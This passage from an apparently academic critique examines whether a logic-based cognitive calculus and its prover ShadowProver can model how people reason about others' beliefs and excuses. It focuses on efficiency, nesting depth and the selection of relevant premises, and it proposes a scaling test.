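Logicists can also reply that people fail on hard cases. Nobody can settle every first-order question, and most people struggle with five levels of belief. Some versions of the calculus limit how deeply operators can be nested, which stops common knowledge from generating infinitely many formulas. With three people and at most three levels, each commonly known fact yields 39 formulas about who knows what. But van de Pol and colleagues' results suggest that a limit on depth would not by itself make the reasoning manageable.

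Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect to run into efficiency problems eventually, but are cautiously optimistic about overcoming them. They suggest reusing common patterns of proof, and point out that people who verify software routinely deal with undecidable problems. But people verifying software can often simplify a problem or let a computer work on it overnight, while someone listening to an excuse has to respond at once. The comparison with human failure would support the calculus as a theory of the mind only if the program were also quick where people are quick and failed where they fail. The reported tests do not compare its times or errors with people's.

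The tests also leave out much of the difficulty of everyday reasoning, because the modeller supplies a small set of relevant premises. Someone who judges Ben may know thousands of things about him, Cara and the museum, and must find the few that matter. Van de Pol and colleagues quote the psychologist Ian Apperly's worry that any of a person's many beliefs might be relevant to what she will do. They add that a model of a mental ability has to scale up from small laboratory tasks to the variety of real life. Peveler and colleagues say their system "scales fine to larger numbers" of blocks and people, but they give no running times for larger cases.

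Researchers could test this by giving ShadowProver the same excuse with 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 irrelevant facts about the museum added to its premises. If the time it took rose steeply, the calculus would need a separate mechanism for selecting relevant facts, such as ACT-R's activation or a language model, before it could explain how people judge excuses in conversation.
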